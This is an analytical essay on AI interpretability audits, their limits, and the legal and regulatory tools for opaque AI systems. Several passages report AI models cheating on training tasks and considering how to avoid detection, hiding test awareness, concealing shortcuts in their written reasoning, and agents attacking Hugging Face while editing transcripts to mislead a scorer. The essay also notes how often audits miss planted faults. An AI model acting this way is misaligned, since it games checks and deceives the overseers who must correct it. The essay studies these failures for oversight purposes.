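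Sparse autoencoders helped in one case. They surfaced features about AI policy and criticism of government, and the agent found the opposition to AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts instead of 1. But with two of the methods that used only prompts, the agent found it in 15 of 16.

The results depend partly on the auditor. In another case, the sparse autoencoder showed features for competitive programming, a strong clue that the model was cheating on programming tests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed it. A human expert might have understood the clue. The benchmark also covers only behaviours that researchers planted, and prompts may work less well against other kinds of concealment. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a study in which auditors who could only prompt the models failed to identify those that deliberately did badly on tests.

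### Internal evidence before a release

In 2026 Anthropic began using a new tool, the natural language autoencoder, when auditing models before release. The tool describes activations in ordinary sentences, so a reader does not have to work out what millions of features mean.

The tool consists of two altered copies of the model under study. One turns a set of activations into a written explanation, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the explanation alone. If h is the original list of activations and ĥ is the rebuilt list, training reduces the squared difference between them:

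loss = ‖h − ĥ‖²

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) relies on the idea that an explanation must contain much of the information in a model's activations if someone can rebuild them from it. The researchers first train both copies of the model on summaries of text so that the explanations are in readable English. The rebuilt activations account for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the originals.

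But this formula doesn't reward an explanation for being true, so the researchers tested one, as Lindsey and colleagues had tested the Texas pattern. The explanation suggested that Claude Opus 4.6, while writing a rhyming couplet, was already preparing to end the second line with "rabbit". They changed the explanation to refer to a mouse, turned the edited text back into activations and used these to alter the model's own. This worked about half the time, and in those cases the model usually ended the line with "mouse" or "house".

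The tool helped researchers audit Opus 4.6. An early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The tool's explanations suggested that the model was treating the user as a native speaker of that language. This led researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

The tool also found signs of unspoken test awareness. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while programming, such as deleting important files, these signs appeared 16 per cent of the time, although the model never mentioned a test. They appeared in less than 1 per cent of real conversations. That difference is a good reason to think the tool detects something real, though nobody can check its readings against the model's state.

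Anthropic says it also used the tool when auditing Claude Mythos Preview and found that the model had internally considered how to avoid detection after cheating on a training task. The company describes no case in which such a finding stopped a release. So far, Anthropic seems to have used the tool to inform its judgement rather than as a test that a model must pass.

This is because the tool's explanations sometimes invent details, such as a white jacket that appears nowhere in the text. Researchers therefore look for themes that recur and try to confirm them by other methods. Anthropic also tried the tool on a version of the model with the planted objective, without giving the auditor the training data. With the tool, the auditor found the objective in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, compared with less than 3 per cent when it had only other tools.

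This is a large improvement, but a clean result from such an audit still means little. Suppose again that there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model is badly behaved. If an audit would catch 15 per cent of bad models and never raises a false alarm, a clean result changes that chance to:

P(bad | clean) = (0.1 × 0.85) / (0.1 × 0.85 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.086

The risk falls only from 10 to 8.6 per cent. An audit that caught 90 per cent of bad models would reduce it to about 1 per cent. For now, the tools are much more useful when they find something, because researchers can then investigate it in other ways.

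### The case against mechanistic interpretability

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the writer Laura Hiscott doubt that the tools will ever become reliable enough. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they argue against trying to explain models through their individual neurons and circuits. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind might be a paragraph, or about a kilobyte, which is a billionth of a terabyte. They say that if such a short explanation could capture what a model does, developers could probably have built a much simpler model instead.

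Even a longer summary has to leave things out, and these will mostly be rare cases. Much of a model's complexity deals with situations that no simple rule covers, and dangerous failures are also likely in those situations. A summary that is correct for 99.9 per cent of prompts could omit the one jailbreak an attacker needs.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that seemed to handle one task, but their explanation worked less well when they slightly changed the question format. In March 2025 the company gave its work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority after disappointing results. The autoencoders were worse than a simple alternative at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

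The argument about compression is a convincing reason not to expect a short account of a whole model. It also counts against Amodei's hope of blocking every jailbreak. But an overseer often has a narrower question, such as whether a model acts differently when it detects a test. The answer could be short even if the model is enormous, just as a doctor can find a tumour on a scan without explaining the rest of the patient's body.

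Hendrycks and Hiscott would accept some of this, because they favour studying broad patterns of activity across many neurons and adjusting traits such as honesty directly. They compare this to the way meteorologists work without following each molecule in the air. But their alternative has problems too, since the honesty tool that misled the agent in AuditBench worked in much the same way.

### What individual neurons do

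Part of their case rests on the belief that a model's parts have no clear meaning, which researchers have recently challenged. In an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that most neurons are understandable. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools. He estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open model, have one main job if positive and negative activations are counted separately. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of neurons in an older model, even by its most generous measure.

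Cammarata thinks researchers mistook growth for disorder. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined unrelated things. He calls his view a working hypothesis and warns that the 90 per cent figure depends on what counts as one job.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar conclusion at Anthropic by studying what neurons contribute to a model's output. One neuron makes the name "John" more likely for two unrelated subjects, the author of a Gospel and a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or less of the cases they sampled.

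If these findings hold, researchers could study a model directly instead of relying on a sparse autoencoder's approximation of it, which may miss things. That would remove one source of error, but there would still be far too much for a person to read. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, report that a model needs only a small share of its neurons for any one token. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same standard to 23 open models and found that the share falls as models grow but the number rises. The smallest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needs about 14,000 neurons for each token and the largest about 286,000. For an answer of 500 tokens from the largest model, that makes:

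286,000 × 500 = 143 million neuron activations

AI systems could read and summarise these, but the summary would again have to leave out most of the detail. The replication has not yet tested the 90 per cent claim itself. testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that outsiders also cannot tell whether the techniques work on companies' private models, which may have a different design.

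The practical results so far are mixed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. DeepMind had similarly disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. But in the same paper, neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, and helped show that most of the unlearning methods tested seem to hide dangerous knowledge instead of removing it. That matters to a regulator when a company says it has removed such knowledge from a model.

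### Anthropic's target for 2027

In April 2025 Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He did not define "most" or say which problems would count. On the published evidence, the company does not seem close. Its new tool finds one planted objective in at most 15 per cent of attempts when the auditor has no training data. In AuditBench, which uses faults that researchers planted, every tool that examined internals scored below 51.6 per cent overall.

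Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also acknowledges that test awareness may be more common than the company believes, and that some forms of misalignment that appear only in certain situations may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. A reliable scan of model internals would have resolved much of this uncertainty.

Interpretability seems to have played no part in investigating a real failure, the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Henry (2026) writes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that METR's 91-page report does not contain the word "interpretability", and that METR could not even send prompts to the main model involved. Henry thinks interpretability went unused partly by choice and partly because the tools are immature. He quotes DeepMind's interpretability team, who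 wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", such as those of agents carrying out long tasks.

Progress could still speed up. Anthropic may have better tools than it has published, and AI agents can now run many interpretability experiments at once. Amodei's longer-term bet, that a reliable scan will exist within five to ten years, could still prove right. But the models that overseers worry about exist now, and companies are using the tools they have to decide whether to release those models.

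### Written reasoning

Reading what a model writes before it answers or acts takes much less work than studying its internals. It doesn't require access to the weights, and another model can check huge amounts of text. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions. OpenAI says its current monitoring system, which was not running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is the company's own estimate, but it is plausible because the agents discussed their plans in English.

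The agents also looked for ways to edit their transcripts, because they believed a scorer would read them. METR judged that they had edited parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined. The changes it found were small, but METR could not rule out that it had missed better ones.

Training can make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence, even when nobody intends it to. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning could therefore have overestimated any improvement in the model's behaviour.

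Amodei gave a similar warning about training a model on the results of a brain scan. Google says this is why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. But a company under pressure may be tempted to remove embarrassing text, and an outsider who reads only the cleaned-up reasoning might not know it had changed.

Interpretability could help by checking whether a model's written reasoning is complete. For example, it has revealed signs that Claude was aware of being tested when its written reasoning didn't mention it. For most purposes, though, interpretability still requires too much computation to replace reading transcripts. Anthropic's tool produces hundreds of tokens of explanation for each set of activations. At 300 tokens per set, explaining the activations for every token in a 10,000-token transcript would produce three million tokens.

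### Whether explanations improve judgement

Even an accurate explanation is useful only if it helps people make better decisions. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and only some participants could see its formula.

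Participants who saw the shorter formula were better at predicting the model's output, but the researchers did not find that they followed the model's advice more closely. Participants who could see the formula were also worse at noticing when the model made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, apparently because the extra information distracted them. This fits a finding by the psychologist Bob Rehder, whom Hendrycks and Hiscott quote, that explanations encourage people to look for general patterns and overlook exceptions.

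In a later trial, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with breathing failure from written cases and X-rays. On their own, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time. A good model's advice raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with images that highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with the images, and the difference between these two drops could have been due to chance. The images should have helped the clinicians notice that something was wrong, but mostly they did not.

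These explanations were for models with one narrow task. Relins and Birks argue that general-purpose models make the problem worse, because they produce fluent reasons that give only "the appearance of explanation". A police officer who reads a model's justification for its summary may trust the summary more without learning how the model produced it.

This evidence suggests that overseers should test whether a tool leads its users to the right conclusions, as AuditBench did with its AI agent, before they rely on it. It does not show that a specialist who audits models full time would be misled in the same way.

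### Who could use the tools

For now, interpretability tools are mostly useful to developers. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) notes that users need specialised software and a deep understanding of model internals, and that the most powerful models are often proprietary. Few regulators have staff with this expertise, and an outside evaluator usually has much less access than the developer. METR (2026), for example, based its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2's ability to do AI research on prompts and some information from Anthropic. A regulator with a legal right to examine a model, such as the EU's AI Office, could ask for more access.

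Regulators need less expertise to read explanations that a tool writes in English, and Anthropic has released the code for one such tool, along with trained versions for several open models. But to use the method on a private frontier model, a regulator would need the model's weights and enough computing power to train two altered copies of it. Otherwise, the regulator would have to rely on the developer's version. The copy that writes the explanations also starts as the model being examined, so a regulator would want evidence that the copy does not share the model's faults.

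A regulator could get some of this evidence without understanding the tools. It could have independent researchers plant hidden behaviours in copies of a company's model and ask the company's auditors to find them. The company would have to let the researchers retrain its model securely, but anyone could understand the resulting success rate. If the rate were low, the company should not rely on a clean audit. A high rate would be weaker evidence that the audits work, because Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than those that arise by accident.

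## Which legal tools need to know why a system acted

Nobody can yet explain most of what a frontier model does, so laws that require an explanation may be hard to apply to these models. An American bank that turns down a loan application, for example, must tell the applicant why. Other laws require only evidence of what happened, as when a regulator orders an unsafe car off the road. Laws that require reasons differ in what they accept as a reason, and a company can often give one without knowing what the model's weights do.

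### Credit refusals in the United States

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the act, does not let the lender say only that the applicant's score was too low. According to the official commentary, the reasons must be factors the lender actually considered, and a list of more than four is unlikely to help. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of employment" can be a sufficient reason.

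This is easy with an old-fashioned scorecard, which gives points for each factor. The lender can compare the applicant's points with the average for people who just passed, and list the largest shortfalls. A trained scoring model is harder to treat this way because the effect of one factor can depend on another. Suppose a model gives a typical applicant a score of 700. Heavy debts alone would lower it to 680, and a short credit history alone would lower it to 690, but the two together lower it to 600. The debts then account for either 20 or 90 of the 100 lost points, depending on which factor the lender considers first. A common method, based on Shapley values from game theory, averages over every order:

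debts: (20 + 90) / 2 = 55 points

credit history: (80 + 10) / 2 = 45 points

Here the lender could list both factors. If there were fifty factors and room for only four, the choice of method could affect which ones the applicant is told about. But the lender can calculate these numbers by changing the inputs and seeing how the score changes, without interpreting the inside of the model.

In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, warned lenders that not understanding their own methods was no defence for failing to give reasons when they deny credit. The bureau has since withdrawn dozens of guidance documents, but the duty to give reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B. In November 2025 the bureau proposed narrowing Regulation B's discrimination rules, but the proposal would not change this duty.

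A language model that reads an applicant's bank statements and recommends a refusal fits the rule badly. It has no fixed list of factors, and the reasons it writes may not match how it reached its recommendation. A cautious lender could use the model only to extract facts, such as monthly income, and leave the decision to a scorecard. An employee can check the extracted income against the bank statement, so the rule gives lenders a good reason to limit the opaque system to tasks that people can verify.

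### An explanation for a phone contract

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her a poor risk. She asked the agency how it had reached this result. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22 that the GDPR entitled her to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data.

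The court said that a complex formula would not be enough, and neither would a detailed description of every step, because a customer could not understand either. It suggested that the agency could instead tell her how different personal data would have changed the result. Sandra Wachter and colleagues had proposed such "counterfactual" explanations in 2017. If x is the customer's data, f the scoring program and t the score she needed, the agency looks for altered data x′ that:

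minimise the distance between x and x′, subject to f(x′) ≥ t

The agency might answer that she would have passed with one fewer unpaid bill. To find this out, it only has to rerun its program with altered data. The agency could still abuse this method, because many different changes might have raised her score enough and it chooses which to mention. The court also said that a company cannot refuse to explain simply by claiming a trade secret. It must show the protected information to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

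The ruling binds courts throughout the EU, but would be awkward to apply to a language model. The model may give different answers to the same application on different runs, so the company would have to test each altered version of the application many times. It might then have to tell a customer that one fewer unpaid bill would have raised her chance of approval from 30 to 80 per cent. That would also reveal that chance played a part in the refusal.

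The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on certain high-risk systems. Rost says the scope and enforceability of this right remain unclear. Abiri cites research by the psychologist Tom Tyler showing that people are more willing to accept an unfavourable decision if the authority gives reasons they can understand. Abiri therefore wants organisations to send a short, plain-language letter whenever a decision has serious consequences.

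### Aircraft software

Certification of aircraft software requires much more. DO-178C, the 2011 standard that American and European regulators accept, grades software by the worst effect its failure could have, from Level A (catastrophic) to Level E (no effect on safety). At the higher levels, developers must link every written requirement to the code that carries it out and to a test. They must also trace code back to a requirement, and remove or justify any code that has no requirement behind it.

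The standard also requires evidence that the tests have exercised the code. Suppose a program sounds a warning if the aircraft is low, its landing gear is up and its speed is below a limit. At Level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Four well-chosen tests can show this, although there are eight possible combinations.

A neural network might pass this part of the standard, which requires tested code, even though its behaviour is almost untested. Its program is a short set of instructions to multiply and add, repeated many times, so a single input may run almost every line. What the network does depends on its weights, and nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement such as "warn the pilot below 500 feet".

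Mathematicians can sometimes prove what a small network will do. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues studied 45 networks, each with 300 neurons, trained to advise drones on avoiding collisions. They proved, for example, that some of the networks would never give a particular piece of advice within a range of positions and speeds. A chatbot has far more neurons, and few of the things people want from it can be written as ranges of numbers.

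European regulators proposed detailed rules for machine learning in aviation in November 2025, and industry bodies have been drafting a separate standard. An American roadmap from 2024 distinguishes systems that stop learning before installation from those that keep learning in flight, which are harder to approve. Engineers can also pair a neural network with conventional software that takes over if the aircraft comes too close to the ground, and they can certify that software in the usual way. This method works when a simple program can detect the danger, as it can with low altitude but not with bad legal advice.

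### Canadian banks and insurers

Friesen (2026) reported in July, in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how*, that Canadian banks and insurers had less than a year to prove to regulators how their AI makes decisions. The rule, the federal financial regulator's Guideline E-23, takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers all kinds of models, including AI.

The guideline is more flexible than Friesen's summary suggests, because how well an institution must be able to explain a model depends on the model's risk. A chatbot that answers questions about branch opening hours needs little explanation, while a model that sets insurance premiums needs much more. The institution must also keep an inventory of its models, rate the risk of each, review it before use and monitor it afterwards. An insurer could satisfy much of the guideline with good records and testing, similar to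 what Kroll recommends. The hard cases will be opaque models in high-risk uses, where the insurer may have to choose a simpler model.

Financial regulators elsewhere have also become less confident that a human reviewer solves the problem. In *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, Alexander (2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body, thought it more important to retain overall accountability. This seems right for opaque systems, because a manager who must answer for the results has a reason to check them, while Narayanan and Kapoor warned that reviewers soon stop looking.

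### Thresholds for training compute

A rule based on computing power requires almost no knowledge of a model's behaviour. Under the EU's AI Act, a model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train falls under the strictest duties unless its developer can show that it does not pose systemic risk. The developer can estimate the total before training begins. For Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, the usual rule of six operations per weight for each token gives:

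6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

Llama 3.1 is therefore above the EU's threshold but below the 10²⁶ that California and New York use.

Such a threshold becomes less accurate as methods improve. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a developer could match a model that once took 10²⁵ operations with an eighth as many:

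10²⁵ / 2^(24/8) = 1.25 × 10²⁴

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changeable for compute thresholds to work well. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds that year as a first filter to select models for closer examination. This is the more sensible way to use them, because a regulator with limited staff can't examine every model closely, and the EU's rules allow the European Commission to add smaller models that have dangerous abilities. But the closer examination still depends on tests, which have weaknesses of their own.

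### Recall and shutdown

As Rost observes, a regulator can order a system shut down without understanding its internal architecture. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car had knocked her into its path. Later that month, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits without anyone first having to explain the car's neural networks. The department said the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented information about their safety.

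Letting a product back onto the market is harder, because the regulator needs evidence that the company has fixed the fault. The FDA has a useful method for medical devices that change after approval. A manufacturer can state in advance which changes it expects to make and how it will test them. It can then make those changes without a new application, but any others need fresh approval. The FDA had authorised more than 1,250 AI devices by early 2025, although none used generative AI. The supplier of a hospital's summary program could in principle submit a similar plan for retraining it. Such a plan would be less reassuring for a general-purpose model, since retraining can change behaviour nobody meant to alter.

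Shutdown powers also require someone with the authority to use them. The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but it has no power to stop a company from releasing one. No authority can recall a model whose weights thousands of people have downloaded. A regulator will hesitate to switch off a model that hospitals and banks cannot work without.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

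People injured by a product usually have to prove that it was defective, which can be difficult if nobody can explain how it works. The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes defects easier to prove. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, and will apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026.

Liability under the directive is strict, so an injured person does not have to prove that the company was careless. The claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people can expect or that the law requires. A claimant who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company does not disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective.

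Even after disclosure, a claimant may still find it excessively difficult to prove a defect or a causal link, particularly when the product is technically or scientifically complex. The court must then presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely. The company can try to prove the opposite.

Suppose a hospital's program leaves a penicillin allergy out of a patient's summary, and the patient has a severe reaction to the drug. The patient could compare the summary with the full record and ask for the supplier's test results. Refusing to hand them over would count against the supplier. The patient would not have to show which weights caused the omission.

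The directive is less helpful for many other harms. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of personal data files, but not damage to reputation, discrimination or purely financial loss. Holmen could not use it to sue for damage to his reputation, though he might have a claim if the false murder story had made him ill. A company might also argue that a chatbot's answer is information, which the directive's introductory text says is not a product.

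Developers also have a defence if the most advanced knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. This could reward ignorance about AI, since a developer might argue that no existing test would have found the defect. Countries can remove the defence for some types of product. The Commission proposed a separate directive to help people who sue over an AI system on the grounds that somebody was at fault, but withdrew it in 2025.

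Each member state has to write the directive into its own law, and some have been slow. Germany had a government bill but no law a year before the deadline. Delay matters because an EU directive does not by itself impose duties on a private company. In a country that misses the deadline, judges must interpret the old law in line with the directive as far as they can, but an injured person cannot rely directly on the new presumptions.

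### The states' suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight American states sued OpenAI in their own state courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the suits were coordinated and share large passages of text. The states mainly allege that OpenAI described its products as safe when they were harmful, especially to children. Florida had sued in June. California sued in November (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026), and Texas has also sued (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

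*Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that the Iowa suit, among other allegations, cites parents who say their teenage son died from taking a combination of drugs that ChatGPT told him was safe. What a court would need to know about the model depends on the legal basis for the claim.

#### Deceptive practices

The eight states rely mainly on consumer protection law. Nebraska's suit, for example, cites two general consumer statutes and one on the design of online services for children, according to KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026). To win a deception claim, a state has to show that what OpenAI told the public was misleading. It could compare the company's claims with its test results, or ask ChatGPT the same medical questions many times. It would not need to explain why the model told the boy that the drugs were safe.

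Iowa's consumer fraud law makes this even easier. The state can obtain an injunction or repayment for consumers without proving that anyone relied on a false statement or that the company knew it was false. Arkansas's attorney general does allege that OpenAI knew about ChatGPT's risks, but that allegation concerns what people at the company knew, which the state can establish through emails and witnesses. The suits cite whistleblowers for this reason.

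The word "safe" is the weak point because it can be read in different ways. If a model gave dangerous advice in one medical conversation in 10,000, a state could call the claim of safety false, while OpenAI could respond that doctors also make mistakes and that it warns users to check important answers. A court would have to decide what ordinary customers thought the company was promising. OpenAI has responded to the suits by saying it has measures to protect young users, including parental controls and reminders to take breaks, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

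#### Negligence

Florida's earlier suit combines claims of deceptive practices, negligence and product liability, as The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* reports. To win on negligence, someone suing over the boy's death would have to prove that OpenAI had a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions, and thereby caused the death.

Courts usually ask whether the company should have foreseen this kind of harm, even if it could not have foreseen this exact conversation. By 2026 it was common knowledge that chatbots sometimes give false medical advice, so the system's opacity is a poor excuse for having no precautions at all. It would be a better excuse if nobody had seen this kind of harm before.

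Causation is harder. The claimant has to show that a reasonable precaution, such as extra training on drug questions, would probably have prevented the dangerous answer. Experts could test this by running the boy's recorded conversation many times on the version he used and on a version with the precaution. If the two versions give the dangerous answer with probabilities p₀ and p₁, the chance that the precaution would have prevented it is at least:

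1 − p₁/p₀

If the original version gives the answer 8 per cent of the time and the safer one 1 per cent, the result is 87.5 per cent, well above the usual standard of "more likely than not". If the safer version still gives it 5 per cent of the time, the result is only 37.5 per cent, which would not be enough on its own. American courts have used similar reasoning about chemicals and cancer, where nobody can show exactly what caused one patient's tumour. No expert would have to interpret the weights, but OpenAI would need to have kept the old version and its settings. The claimant would also have to prove that the boy acted on the advice, which does not depend on how the model works.

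#### Product liability

Under strict product liability, a claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness, but a court must first accept that the chatbot is a product. The legal presentation *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) explains that this classification matters because product law is well developed and, some would say, "highly punitive", while the rules for services and speech are more favourable to companies. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother whose 14-year-old son had died by suicide to pursue product claims against the company Character.AI over its app's design, but not over the ideas the app expressed. The case later settled, so no higher court has reviewed that distinction.

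The parents would probably argue that ChatGPT had a design defect. A manufacturing defect, such as a cracked wheel on one bicycle, makes one item differ from the maker's design, but all users of a given version of ChatGPT get answers from the same weights. For a design defect, many states require evidence of a safer design the company could reasonably have used. A comparison with a safer model, or with the same model plus a filter for questions about drugs, could meet that requirement. Florida also allows a jury to ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, which requires even less technical evidence.

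#### Remedies that require more knowledge

Proving that OpenAI broke the law would thus require little knowledge of how its models work, but some of the remedies would require a great deal. Stan (2026) reports in *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* that Arkansas wants the court to stop the company from testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work. The state also wants a ban on self-improving models until OpenAI can show that they will act in line with human values.

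Nobody has a reliable way to show this. A model may recognise the monitors' tests, and audits of model internals still miss most planted faults. The court might keep the ban in place for many years if it demanded convincing proof, or lift it on weak evidence if it accepted clean test results. A narrower order would be easier to enforce. For example, the court could require OpenAI to keep its models off outside networks during tests, which inspectors could check with ordinary security tools.

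Monetary penalties are simpler. Arkansas seeks $10,000 for each violation and another $10,000 for each one that harmed an older or disabled person. If a court counted one violation for each of 100,000 users, the basic penalty could reach $1 billion. OpenAI might prefer to settle, as Meta did over children's safety for $18 billion, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). A settlement could leave the legal questions about opaque models unanswered.

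### Rost's comparison of six arrangements

These examples suggest that opacity weakens people's ability to challenge a decision more than it weakens the power to stop a system. In April 2026 Rost reached a similar conclusion from a comparison of six ways of governing AI or a comparable technology. He judged each by six criteria from political theory:

- Legitimacy: the people subject to decisions receive public reasons that they could accept.
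- Accountability: an outside body can learn what happened, demand a justification and impose consequences.
- Corrigibility: someone outside has the power to correct or stop the system.
- Non-domination: the people affected can challenge decisions.
- Subsidiarity: authority lies at the lowest level that can use it effectively.
- Resilience: the arrangement can keep working under stress.

He arranged the cases by how far the systems' abilities exceed their overseers'. International nuclear inspection appears only as an analogy, because some people propose it as a model for AI.

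| Arrangement | Legitimacy | Non-domination | Corrigibility | Resilience | Accountability | Subsidiarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court rules on sentencing software | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Adequate | Strained | Adequate |
| FDA rules on AI medical devices | Adequate | Adequate | Strong | Strained | Strong | Adequate |
| EU AI Act | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Adequate | Strained | Adequate |
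| Nuclear inspection | Adequate | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Strong | Strong |
| UK AI Security Institute | Strained | Strained | Failing | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
| Developers' voluntary commitments | Failing | Failing | Strained | Failing | Failing | Strained |

Rost finds that legitimacy and non-domination suffer most consistently, while corrigibility and resilience depend more on how well people design the institution. He offers the plausible explanation that a defendant cannot effectively challenge a risk score without knowing its basis, but a court can still restrict the software. The Wisconsin Supreme Court did this in 2016 when it told judges not to let a COMPAS score decide a sentence.

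The ratings support this only weakly. Legitimacy is strained or failing in four of the six cases and non-domination in five, compared with three each for corrigibility and resilience. Changing one or two ratings could remove much of the difference. Sentencing software has the most modest abilities, yet its legitimacy and non-domination are already rated as strained. Secrecy is enough to explain those ratings. Rost also accepts that legitimacy and non-domination may be hard to secure wherever people delegate power, with or without AI.

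#### Where disclosure fails

Rost thinks disclosure stops working once a system reacts to scrutiny. COMPAS would give the same scores even if a court made its owner publish the method, but a model that recognises tests may behave differently when someone examines it.

He identifies a separate problem with voluntary commitments: companies judge themselves, and nobody outside can act on what they publish. But this is an institutional weakness that a law can correct, as the EU has begun to do by letting its AI Office inspect models.

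Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure traces of uranium, and they don't have to be smarter than the equipment. An AI test, by contrast, can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one, even if the model conceals nothing. Rost's emphasis on systems that react therefore explains only part of why disclosure fails.

#### Capable systems and weak institutions

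Rost acknowledges that the most capable systems in his comparison are also governed by some of the weakest institutions. Voluntary commitments are rated strained or failing on all six criteria, but that might be because they are voluntary. The FDA, which has legal powers and long experience, regulates more sophisticated systems than the sentencing software that courts use, yet only one of its ratings is strained, compared with three for the courts. Rost says that without the voluntary commitments, the remaining cases would not support even a hypothesis that governance weakens as systems become more capable.

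He suggests a way to test whether disclosure fails because a system is very capable or because it reacts to scrutiny. If reaction to scrutiny is the cause, disclosure should still work for a very capable but passive system, such as one that predicts the shapes of proteins, and a less capable system that changes its behaviour when tested should be harder to govern. Researchers would need to compare such systems under institutions of similar strength, with several people rating each case independently.

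## How companies and governments handled four incidents

In 2026, four incidents tested how well companies and governments could notice, stop and correct failures of AI systems. Two involved products in everyday use, xAI's chatbot Grok and Waymo's driverless cars. The other two involved agents inside OpenAI and Anthropic that acted on other people's computers. Each incident raises the same questions about who noticed, how long it took, who held the information, who could order a change, and what changed afterwards.

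### Sexualised images made with Grok

Users can ask Grok to alter photographs through its account on X, the social network that Elon Musk also owns. Around the end of December 2025, many asked Grok to show real people undressed or in bikinis, then shared the pictures without those people's consent. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, also received reports of sexualised images of children.

Anyone could see the problem because the requests and images were public. The research group AI Forensics examined images from 25 December to 1 January, drawing on 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok. According to Computer Weekly, 53 per cent of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81 per cent of those showed women.

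Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and gave it four days to explain how it would protect British users. X met the deadline, The National (2026) reported, but Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. According to Ofcom (2026), X said by 15 January that it had taken measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. That was three weeks after the start of the period AI Forensics studied.

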